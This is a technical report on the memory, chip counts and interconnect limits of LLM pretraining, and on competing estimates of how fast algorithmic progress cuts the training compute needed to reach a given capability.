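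*AdamPM* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets neighbouring weights share an average. In *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2025) matched or beat Adam with 35–45% of its total memory, though on models of only 60 million to 1 billion parameters.

*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) notes that storing the averages in fewer bits saves memory but introduces errors, and that converting them back and forth can slow training unless developers write special code. Ji and colleagues add that many memory-saving optimisers need more computation or more tuning, so Adam remains the usual choice for pretraining.

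Developers can also offload data, which means moving it from the chip's fast memory to the server's ordinary memory, which is larger and cheaper but slower to reach. The optimiser state is easiest to move, because updating a weight takes little arithmetic and an ordinary processor can do it. Lian and colleagues found that older offloading software left the AI chip idle 40–50% of the time. They used the GH200, which joins an H100-type chip to an ordinary processor over a 900 GB/s link, compared with 32 to 64 GB/s in older servers. With their software, 16 GH200s could train a model with 200 billion parameters. The software also trained models small enough not to need offloading up to 67% faster, partly because the chip had room to keep its activations.

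*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun et al., 2026) kept everything except activations in ordinary memory and sent the weights to the chip one layer at a time. This let a single H200 with 1.5 TB of ordinary memory train models of up to 120 billion parameters, which fits the 12-byte rule (120 billion × 12 bytes = 1.44 TB). *Horizon-LM* (2026) reports the same result with a similar design.

The loss of speed was moderate. On an A100, the method delivered 114 to 128 trillion FLOP/s, or 37–41% of peak, about the same share as large clusters achieve. It reaches such speeds by processing many tokens each time it loads a layer, about 160,000 in one test on a GH200. It slows down as layers get wider.

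Offloading could in principle reduce the minimum for a 671-billion-parameter model to a few chips, since three to five servers with 2 to 4 TB of ordinary memory each would hold the 8 TB. But Yuan and colleagues tested only single chips, and they describe the method as a way to tune existing models. The largest model they tested was gpt-oss-120b, whose original training took OpenAI 2.1 million H100-hours. One chip working at the same rate would need about 240 years.

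### Why speed usually matters more than memory

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. At the GB300's measured 1.65 PFLOP/s, the minimum of 28 chips needed to hold the model would take about 830 days to train it. Finishing in 90 days would take about 260 chips. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take the minimum of 75 chips needed to hold that model more than five years.

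The same numbers give the run length at which memory becomes the binding limit. Let a be the share of parameters active on each token, T the number of training tokens, m the memory per chip in bytes and s the delivered FLOP/s per chip. The run needs 6 × a × parameters × T FLOP, and the smallest cluster has 12 × parameters ÷ m chips. Dividing the FLOP by the cluster's speed cancels the number of parameters:

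longest run before memory sets the chip count = a × T × m ÷ (2 × s)

For DeepSeek-V3, which uses 5.5% of its parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, this is about 2.3 years. For a model that used every parameter on every token, it would be 41 years, so the floor matters mainly for MoE models. A faster chip with the same memory, such as Rubin, also shortens the time.

Falling training compute has the same effect if the model stays the same size. If compute fell threefold each year, the number of chips needed for a 90-day run would drop from 260 to the floor of 28 in about two years, or to the more realistic floor of 50 in about 18 months. After that, better algorithms would make the run shorter, but the site would stay the same size.

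Models of a given benchmark ability have also got smaller, which lowers the minimum chip count. The 20.9 billion parameters of gpt-oss-20b need about 250 GB, so one GB300 has just enough memory to hold them. But if Li is right that GPT-4's factual knowledge takes around 600 billion parameters, a developer who wants that knowledge still needs about 25 GB300s, or offloading.

### How chips divide the work

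Developers have four main ways to split training among chips, and most large runs combine several. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives formulas for the traffic each one creates. The table applies these formulas to a hypothetical model with 100 layers and 121 billion parameters, trained on 4 million tokens per step and split eight ways.

| Method | What each chip gets | What the chips exchange | Values moved per step |
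|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline parallelism | A group of neighbouring layers | Activations, where one group meets the next | 0.7 trillion |
| Data parallelism | Its own share of the tokens | Gradients, once per step | 1.7 trillion |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Activations, at every layer | 8.5 trillion |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, at every layer | 138 trillion |

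The expert figure assumes an MoE model of the same width and depth that sends each token to one expert. Models that use several experts per token move more data.

Tensor parallelism moves about 80 times as much data as data parallelism does, and a chip usually can't start the next layer until the partial results arrive, so link speed is critical. Chips in the same server or rack communicate over a scale-up network, and racks communicate over a slower scale-out network. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) gives 900 GB/s per H100 inside a server and 100 GB/s between servers, counting both directions.

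In the example, each of eight H100s would calculate for about 15 minutes per step and receive about 34 TB of partial results. Receiving them would take a little over a minute if the chips were in one server but more than 11 minutes if they were spread across several. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split each layer of a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, each V100 reached less than 5% of its peak speed.

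Pipeline parallelism needs the least traffic, but chips wait for each other at the start and end of each step. If the software cuts the batch into k pieces and sends them through n groups of layers, the chips are busy for k ÷ (n − 1 + k) of the time. With 8 groups, that is 53% for 8 pieces and 82% for 32. A newer schedule removes the waiting but needs about twice as much memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the extra memory negligible because large clusters have memory to spare. A cluster with barely enough memory may have to accept some waiting, as well as the extra calculation from discarding activations.

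### Why a single rack avoids the worst traffic

According to Nvidia, each chip in a GB300 rack has 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth to the other 71 chips and 800 gigabits per second to the rest of the cluster. Counting both directions, the outside link carries 200 GB/s, so the links inside the rack are nine times as fast, the same ratio as for the H100. But the group of chips joined by fast links is larger than the H100's, so expert and tensor traffic can stay inside the rack, and only the gradients have to leave it. Software can send the gradients while the chips calculate, which helps explain why Nvidia's chips lost so little speed in its 1,024-chip test.

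Better software can partly make up for slow links between chips. DeepSeek's H800s had slower links than the H100. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism and did most of the communication for the model's mixture-of-experts layers while the chips were computing.

A developer who uses only one rack needs no scale-out network for training. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB of fast memory. A model with 671 billion parameters takes up about half of that at 16 bytes per parameter, which leaves ample room for activations. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters is slightly too large to fit even at 12 bytes per parameter, though a smaller optimiser state would make it fit. At the measured speed, one rack would repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in about 320 days and draw about 150 kW with cooling. The training time is a best case because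 it excludes stoppages.

### Where communication begins to limit large runs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied how large a training run could become before chips spent too much time waiting for data. For a run of a given size, their program searches for the smallest cluster and the best mix of the four methods that would finish it in three months.

Utilisation falls as clusters grow because each chip's share of the calculation shrinks faster than the amount of data it has to move, much as a cube's volume shrinks faster than its surface. Giving each chip more tokens per step would help, but beyond the critical batch size, extra tokens barely improve the step.

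For H100s, they found that utilisation stays close to that of a single chip up to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, around 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute. At 0.4 PFLOP/s per chip, a three-month run of that size would need about 6 million H100s. At around 10³¹ FLOP, a three-month run becomes impossible with any number of chips, because many operations must happen in sequence and each adds a delay of a few microseconds.

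They stress that the estimate is uncertain. If the critical batch size grows with training compute as fast as one DeepSeek study suggests, the first limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which they consider rather optimistic. The model leaves out chip failures and assumes that experts share the work evenly, so real clusters would do somewhat worse. Even if the estimate were 100 times too high, GPT-4's training run would still be below the limit.

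Erdil and Besiroglu turned the model into a public simulator and tested it on the GTX 580, a 3 GB gaming card, two of which trained the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012. They found that about 16 million of these cards could have finished a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three months with good utilisation. The best arrangement had 1,024 copies of the AI model, each spread over 16,384 cards. At about $300 each, the cards would have cost around $5 billion, compared with about $400 million for GPT-4's A100s. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* puts the cost at about ten times that of modern hardware.

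That comparison overstates the gap, because 10²⁶ FLOP is nearly five times GPT-4's training compute. In proportion, GPT-4's run would have taken about 3.5 million cards, costing $1 billion in total. The facility would have been a bigger obstacle than the price. At Nvidia's rating of 244 W per card, the cards alone would have drawn about 850 MW, compared with around 24 MW for GPT-4's entire site.

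The result is also theoretical, since some of the card's specifications are guesses and the simulator assumes that nothing breaks. If the cards failed as often as Meta's H100s, a cluster of 3.5 million would stop about once a minute.

### Which limit applies at each scale

The limit that matters depends on the number of chips. The next table shows DeepSeek-V3's pretraining on different numbers of GB300s. It assumes 4 million tokens per step, one copy of the model per rack where there are enough racks, and gradients sent in 16 bits.

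| GB300s | Fast memory | Run time at measured speed | Calculation per step | Gradient exchange per step | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 TB | 6.3 years | 54 seconds | – | Memory |
| 100 | 29 TB | 7.6 months | 5.4 seconds | under 0.4 seconds | Chip speed |
| 1,000 | 288 TB | 23 days | 0.5 seconds | about 0.4 seconds | Chip speed, with the network close behind |
| 10,000 | 2,880 TB | 2.3 days | 0.05 seconds | about 0.4 seconds | Network |

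Ten chips can't hold the model without offloading, and even with offloading the run would take more than six years. One hundred chips have more than enough memory, so only more or faster chips would shorten the run. With 1,000 chips, the developer can still exchange gradients during computation without slowing the run, but only by a small margin.

At 10,000 chips, exchanging gradients would take about seven times as long as calculating them, so the run could not finish in 2.3 days. The developer could use larger batches, up to the critical batch size, or train a larger model, as developers with 10,000 chips usually do. Exchange and calculation take equal time at about 1,400 chips for this model, and would do so at a higher chip count for a model that needs more calculation per parameter. Network speed therefore limits how quickly a developer can repeat an old run on a big cluster, but a developer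 who can wait most of a year needs little more than one rack.

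## How fast the compute for a given capability is falling

Most researchers think the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, but their central estimates run from about 2.5-fold to 60-fold. These differences compound, so after two years, matching GPT-4, which took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, would take about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the requirement fell threefold a year and about 5 × 10²² if it fell twentyfold. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study holds fixed and how it handles a small, noisy set of models.

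### A leftward shift of the curve

If a developer trains several models with the same methods but different amounts of compute, and plots their capability against compute on a logarithmic axis, the points lie roughly on a rising line. Better algorithms or data move the line to the left, because each level of capability takes less compute. Algorithmic progress is the size of that shift, expressed as the factor by which the required compute falls.

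In an invented example, reaching some capability took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with last year's methods and takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with this year's, so the line has moved left by a factor of 3. A developer who still spends 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP now gets a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year. Researchers call this larger number the effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

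The definition gives a single saving factor for runs of all sizes only if the new line is parallel to the old one. In Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho points out that some innovations make the line steeper, so they cut compute by a larger factor in big runs than in small ones. A yearly rate measured on runs of 10²³ FLOP may then be wrong for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation also fits the definition poorly, because it reduces the compute needed to match an existing stronger model but doesn't let a developer go beyond that model with the same compute.

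In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, Scher (2025) separates two quantities that are often both called algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a level of capability that someone has already reached, so it determines how small a facility could reproduce an old capability. Frontier progress is how much further the best models would advance if compute stayed fixed. It is hard to observe, because nobody knows what the methods of 2012 would have achieved with a modern amount of compute. Catch-up progress is probably faster, since later developers can train on a stronger model's outputs and already know that the goal is reachable.

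### Fitting an equation to many models

The most widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them. Their measure of performance was loss on three standard collections of text, so the estimate covers pretraining only. They started from a known scaling law and added the passage of time:

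loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

A model's effective parameters are its actual parameters multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with publication date, and its effective data is defined the same way. The fit finds the growth rates that best explain why newer models predict text better than older ones with the same parameters and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

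The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 6.1 months, or fell about fourfold a year, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Across all versions, the median halving time was 7.5 months, which is the familiar threefold a year, with an interval of roughly 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

An earlier preprint of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gave a narrower interval of 5 to 14 months, or about twofold to fivefold a year. That version is probably the source of the range of 2 to 6 times in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and of the similar range Epoch AI uses to calculate the longest sensible run. Both ranges therefore understate the uncertainty in the published paper.

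If training methods had become three times as efficient every year, they would have improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found no gain even half that large in their data, and they warn that their work is not compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones. The threefold rate is safer for estimating the compute needed next year than a decade from now.

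*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also led by Anson Ho, replaces loss with the combined capability score from many benchmarks. The equation is simpler:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability improves with more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 model families. The four models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences between them should reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for other models, and it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models not known to be distilled. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

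The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gives a fourfold fall a year and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold fall. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1-fold (no fall) to 50-fold. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but found no good reason to drop it. Estimating k from every model with a compute figure gives a fall of only 2.7-fold to 3.5-fold a year. They expect this to be too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit counts some of the gains from methods as gains from compute.

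### Drawing lines through the cheapest models

The other common method is to pick a capability level, find the first model that reached it, and then find each later model that reached it with less compute than any before it. The slope of a line through those models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall in compute.

As a check on their main result, Ho and colleagues sorted models into bands of capability and fitted a line in each band where at least three models set new records for low compute. The yearly falls in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The researchers called the method quite unreliable.

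Scher relies on it, using models from 2023 to 2025. The compute figures are Epoch AI's, with some corrections, and the capability scores come from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. At seven of the twelve capability levels that yielded a line, compute fell between 8-fold and 26-fold a year. The median was 16-fold. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

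Most of the gap between the median and the weighted average comes from one level, a score of 45, where the line fell 30,000-fold a year but covered only the seven months from February to September 2025. Without that level, the weighted average drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold, so the median is the better summary.

Scher's data also include a trend for GPT-4's level of capability. GPT-4 scored 21.5 and was the first model in the data above 20. Between March 2023 and July 2025, eight models set successive records for low compute at that level, and the trend line through them falls 8.6-fold a year. Removing any one model gives a rate between 8-fold and 33-fold. The model gpt-oss-20b reached at least GPT-4's benchmark level about two years and five months after GPT-4's release with around an eightieth of the compute, a fall of about 6-fold a year. On benchmark scores, the compute needed for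 GPT-4's level has probably fallen by roughly 6-fold to 9-fold a year.

Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and beat it on benchmarks. At that rate, the compute needed falls at least 40-fold a year. Part of the newer model's lead came from reasoning at length before answering, but the two performed very similarly before any post-training. One pair of models over a few months can't establish a trend, but it shows that tenfold savings can happen within a year.

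Based on these results and older studies, Scher expects the compute needed for a given capability to fall about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Why the two methods disagree

The line method follows the most efficient models, while the main fitted estimates follow the most capable ones. Developers at the frontier often accept some inefficiency to get the best model quickly. When Ho and colleagues applied their equation to the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they estimated that the compute needed fell 9-fold a year instead of 6-fold.

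Short periods also exaggerate errors in the line method. If a line has only two models six months apart, and the compute estimate for the later one is three times too low, the yearly rate comes out nine times too high. OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Projected over a year, that is a fall of about 240 million-fold, which is not a useful measure of progress in methods.

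Errors in compute estimates don't cancel out, because the method always picks the lowest figure. A model is likely to set a record if its compute is underestimated, and is usually left out of the trend if its compute is overestimated. Scher's early results showed the compute needed falling around 200-fold a year, until he found mistakes in the estimates for a few small models.

Comparisons at a "fixed" level can also be imprecise. GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data above the levels of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because the data lack compute figures for weaker models from before 2023. A later model that scores 6 therefore counts as matching GPT-4 at the level of 5. *A Rosetta Stone* has a related problem because its bands are 0.3 units wide. With k at 0.168, that width corresponds to about a sixfold difference in compute, so a weaker model at the bottom of a band can appear to match a stronger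 one at the top with much less compute.

Fitted equations use the whole dataset and smooth out many of these accidents, but they can be wrong in ways that more data would not reveal. If the lines relating capability to compute aren't straight or parallel, or if k changes over time, the calculated rate mixes different things.

### Selection bias

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, criticises the assumption in the 2024 study's equation that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. In reality some are ahead, and a developer's methods affect how much compute and data it decides to use.

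If the developers with the best methods can lead the market without using huge datasets, their small runs will do nearly as well as their rivals' large ones, and data will look less useful than it is. The fit will then attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, and the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too high. If the best developers instead use the largest datasets, the fit will attribute some of the effect of their methods to data, and the estimate will be too low. Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the bias always runs in these directions.

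The bias could be large, because the estimated rate is calculated by dividing by β, the benefit of more data. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, whereas the 2024 study's fit gave about 0.04. Whitfill tentatively concludes that the study may have overstated the growth rate by a factor of about nine. If that applied to the full estimate, a threefold yearly fall would become about 13%, and GPT-4's requirement would drop by only about a fifth in two years.

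Whitfill doesn't claim that this is the true rate. The two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 93% when better methods were used with less data, and as 16.5% when they were used with more. A rate of 13% is also hard to reconcile with gpt-oss-20b, even allowing for its long reasoning and any help from stronger models. Whitfill and two co-authors made a statistical estimate of threefold a year, with an interval from 2-fold to 40-fold.

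Estimating k within single model families, as *A Rosetta Stone* does, avoids much of this bias, but the paper's estimate rests on only twelve Meta models. To address the bias, Whitfill prefers experiments in which researchers choose the compute and the methods themselves. Epoch AI's essay describes one such study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which trained old and new designs side by side and estimated that the compute needed falls 2.23-fold a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP. Its largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The figure also leaves out post-training and relies on other work to estimate the gains from better data.

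### Rohin Shah's objections to the 60-fold estimate

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on *A Rosetta Stone*, criticised Scher's result in comments on the post. He first argued that it depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without those models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong.

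His other objections are stronger. The yearly falls at different capability levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and a method that produces such a spread is sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much. Shah also thought one average could not describe both catching up with an inefficient model and catching up with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. He expected the figures to be too high because developers of later models train harder for the benchmarks and use more reasoning. Still, he agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress.

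Scher and Shah ended with similar forecasts. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later, the least training compute needed to score 65 would be around 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall. Shah predicted around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of about 13-fold, though he warned that the measure would tend to overstate true progress. Checking these forecasts requires reliable compute figures for the small models of 2026, which developers seldom publish.

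### What benchmark scores and compute figures leave out

The choice of benchmarks can raise the measured rate even if nobody cheats. The Intelligence Index gives a lot of weight to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. OpenAI had little reason to train GPT-4 for such tasks, so GPT-4 does poorly on the index and a small modern model easily beats it. Scher defends the choice by arguing that people care about what models can do now. The index is reasonable for predicting the compute needed to train useful models, but it is a weak guide to the compute needed to reproduce GPT-4. Anson Ho thinks training for benchmarks should make readers only slightly more sceptical of the measured rate, since models carry some of their gains over to other tasks.

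Post-training causes a different distortion, because it raises benchmark scores but the compute figures usually exclude it. If a developer used as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, the true requirement would be twice the recorded one. Scher believes post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of models in the data, but notes that Grok 4 used a lot of compute for post-training. The assumption becomes riskier as developers devote a larger share of their compute to post-training.

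The few estimates for post-training are rough. According to the Epoch AI essay, early reasoning models improved scores on the GPQA and MATH benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Anthropic's safety policy assumes a threefold gain a year from post-training, a figure the company calls informal.

The compute figures also leave out the cost of long reasoning. Scher scored each model at its highest reasoning setting and argues that this cost rarely matters for dangerous uses, citing a study in which a successful software exploit cost about $24 to produce. Shah replied that the cost of running the model does matter for the hardest useful tasks. His objection is somewhat relevant to a small site, since the same chips may have to run the model after training it.

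### Estimates from 2026

After weighing these problems in February 2026, Anson Ho guessed that the compute needed for a given capability falls around 10-fold a year when all training compute is counted, including post-training. His 80% interval ran from 2-fold to 50-fold, and he added that the guess might change from day to day. The earlier calculation of the longest sensible run, which relied on estimates for pretraining, used 10-fold as its high case.

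The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is much lower, at about 2.5-fold a year (range 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold). It pools four studies but gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, because the paper is about whether AI systems could speed up AI research, which depends most on the supply of running models. Although the other three studies concern training, the estimate is only indirect evidence about how fast training sites can shrink.

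| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 7.5 months |
| Ho and colleagues, fitted equation | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 5 months |
| Ho and colleagues, lines | Benchmarks, cheapest models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 | 4 months |
| Scher, median | Benchmarks, cheapest models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | – | 3 months |
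| Scher, weighted average | The same | 57-fold | – | 2 months |
| Scher, forecast | The following year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 3 months |
| Anson Ho, best guess | All training compute | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 4 months |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running models | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 9 months |

The rows are not fully independent, because Anson Ho led or wrote four of them and Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates. As of late November 2026, the newest estimate of the yearly rate in *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, was Ho's from February. Policy writers have had to quote the full range of estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites 3-fold to 60-fold.

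### Magic's claim of a fiftyfold saving

Magic, a company that builds AI models for coding, reported a larger saving than most of these yearly rates imply. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) claims that the company's recipe matches the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a model that has been through pretraining only, with about 50 times fewer FLOP and at a cost of around $500,000. DeepSeek lists 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens for V4 Pro, so its pretraining took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A fiftieth of that is about 1.9 × 10²³.

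At the GB300's measured speed, a 90-day run of that size would need about 15 chips, compared with about 730 for DeepSeek's run. Fifteen GB300s can hold at most about 360 billion parameters during training without offloading or a smaller optimiser state.

Magic measured loss in bits per byte, which allows a fair comparison between models that divide text into different tokens. It trained models at several scales, fitted a curve of loss against compute, and used the curve to estimate the compute needed to match each rival's loss. The test material included Magic's own code, code bought from other startups, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to unpublished maths problems. Magic removed test documents that closely resembled its training data.

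| Test material | Saving against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Saving against Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48-fold | 47-fold |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45-fold | 35-fold |
| Computer science papers | 120-fold | 69-fold |
| Physics papers | 29-fold | 24-fold |
| Maths papers | 21-fold | 22-fold |
| Worked maths solutions | 127-fold | 15-fold |

The savings vary widely with the material. Magic did least well on maths papers, where its advantage over DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash was only 12-fold. The worked solutions are a doubtful test because Magic generated them with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A base model will predict such text better if its training data contained similar machine-written reasoning, which may be why Nemotron did so much better than DeepSeek on the worked solutions.

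Magic also deliberately gave low priority to local news, sports and facts about well-known people. It compared its recipe with the best open model across 167 domains. The scale on the published chart goes down to 0.01, and values below 1 mean the open model is ahead, so Magic probably trails in some domains. That would fit Li's finding that better methods do little to reduce the model size needed for factual knowledge. A developer who wanted GPT-4's breadth might save much less compute than one who wanted a coding model.

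Small errors in loss greatly change the claimed compute saving. On private code, Magic's loss fell only from 0.202 to 0.194 when it used ten times as much compute, so near that point a 1% error in a rival's loss would change the claimed saving by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.8. Magic found faults in some of the software it used to run the rival models, then had Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, independently confirm the rivals' results. Fireworks did not check Magic's own model, and no outside group appears to have done so.

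Even if the claim is right, it compares two recipes at one moment, so it doesn't give a yearly rate. DeepSeek's recipe may not have been the most efficient one available. Magic itself cites evidence that Kimi K3 was 2.5 times as efficient as Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, and that Meta's Muse Spark was 3.3 times as efficient. On those figures, Magic's lead on private code falls from 31-fold over K2 to roughly 12-fold over K3 and 9-fold over Muse Spark. K3 followed K2 by about a year, so Moonshot's gain over that year was close to the threefold rate from 2024.

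## Why the requirement falls, and whether a small developer can share in it

By August 2025 OpenAI had matched GPT-4's exam scores with gpt-oss-20b, which took about an eightieth of GPT-4's training compute. Changes in model design explain little of that reduction, because GPT-4 already used the most valuable one. Better data, copying from stronger models, post-training and longer reasoning probably explain most of it. A small developer can use all of these, but several depend on what larger developers publish or sell.

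### Architecture and optimisers

The most valuable change was a new architecture, or way of arranging a model's calculations. Before 2017 the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. That year Google researchers introduced the Transformer, which relates all the tokens in a passage to each other at once. Almost every leading language model since, including GPT-4, has been a Transformer.

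Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute such changes save. They trained a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, then swapped one modern component at a time for an older one and recorded how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| AdamW optimiser, compared with an older, simpler one | 1.87 times |
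| Rescaling values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark each token's position | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedule for the size of each training step | under 1.05 times |

These savings overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates for everything except the optimiser predicts a 3.43-fold saving, but a Transformer with all four older components needed only 1.33 times as much compute as a modern one. Old components seem to work better with each other than with modern ones, so combining the gains claimed in separate papers overstates the total.

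The switch from LSTMs to Transformers was different, because its value grew with the size of the run. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach the same loss, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues fitted each architecture's results to the same equation:

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the lowest loss any model can reach. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Dividing the first by the second and subtracting 1 gives 0.39, so the LSTM's disadvantage grows as compute to the power 0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase.

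Extending these lines to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which the researchers treat as the frontier of 2025, gives a total saving of 21,400 times since 2017. (The largest runs actually use far more compute, but the paper follows the trend for a broad set of notable models.)

| Change | Saving at 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 846 times |
| Better balance of parameters and data | nearly 10 times |
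| Mixture of experts | 2 times (from other studies) |
| Four Transformer refinements together | 1.33 times |

The gain from better balance also depends on scale. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to use most of any extra compute to add parameters. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules work about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the older one becomes increasingly wasteful above that.

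The total saving from 2012 to 2023 is 6,930-fold, which gives the 2.23-fold yearly rate. The extrapolation is sensitive to the exponents. In one check, Gundlach and colleagues held the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction. The total saving ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold around a lower central figure of 3,360-fold, or about 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year.

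A yearly rate of improvement measured against LSTMs doesn't apply to a developer who wants to match GPT-4. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of increasingly large MoE models appears to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2 times. GPT-4 was a Transformer and reportedly an MoE model, so a developer matching its performance can't get those savings again. The better balance of parameters and data might be an exception, since DeepMind published it in the year OpenAI trained GPT-4.

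Other estimates allow for a larger saving from design. One study cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* put the saving from MoE at about 7 times at 10²² FLOP, and another put it at about 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that the saving grows with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, offers a guess that all improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the better balance, saved less than 10 times, or about 30% a year. Its writer admits to having no experience of training language models. Even at 30% a year, these improvements would explain less than a factor of 2 of the difference between GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b.

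### Savings that appear only in large runs

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) calls an improvement compute-independent if it saves a similar share of compute in small and large runs. A compute-dependent improvement helps in a large run but does little in a small one, or even harms it. Using published results, the paper estimates that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 20–50 and mixture of experts (MoE) by a factor of 7–11, and it classes both as compute-dependent. Rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which it classes as compute-independent, each cut compute by an estimated factor of only about 1.7.

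They also trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A saving below 1 in the table means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Class | Saving, 50 million | Saving, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
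| Three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

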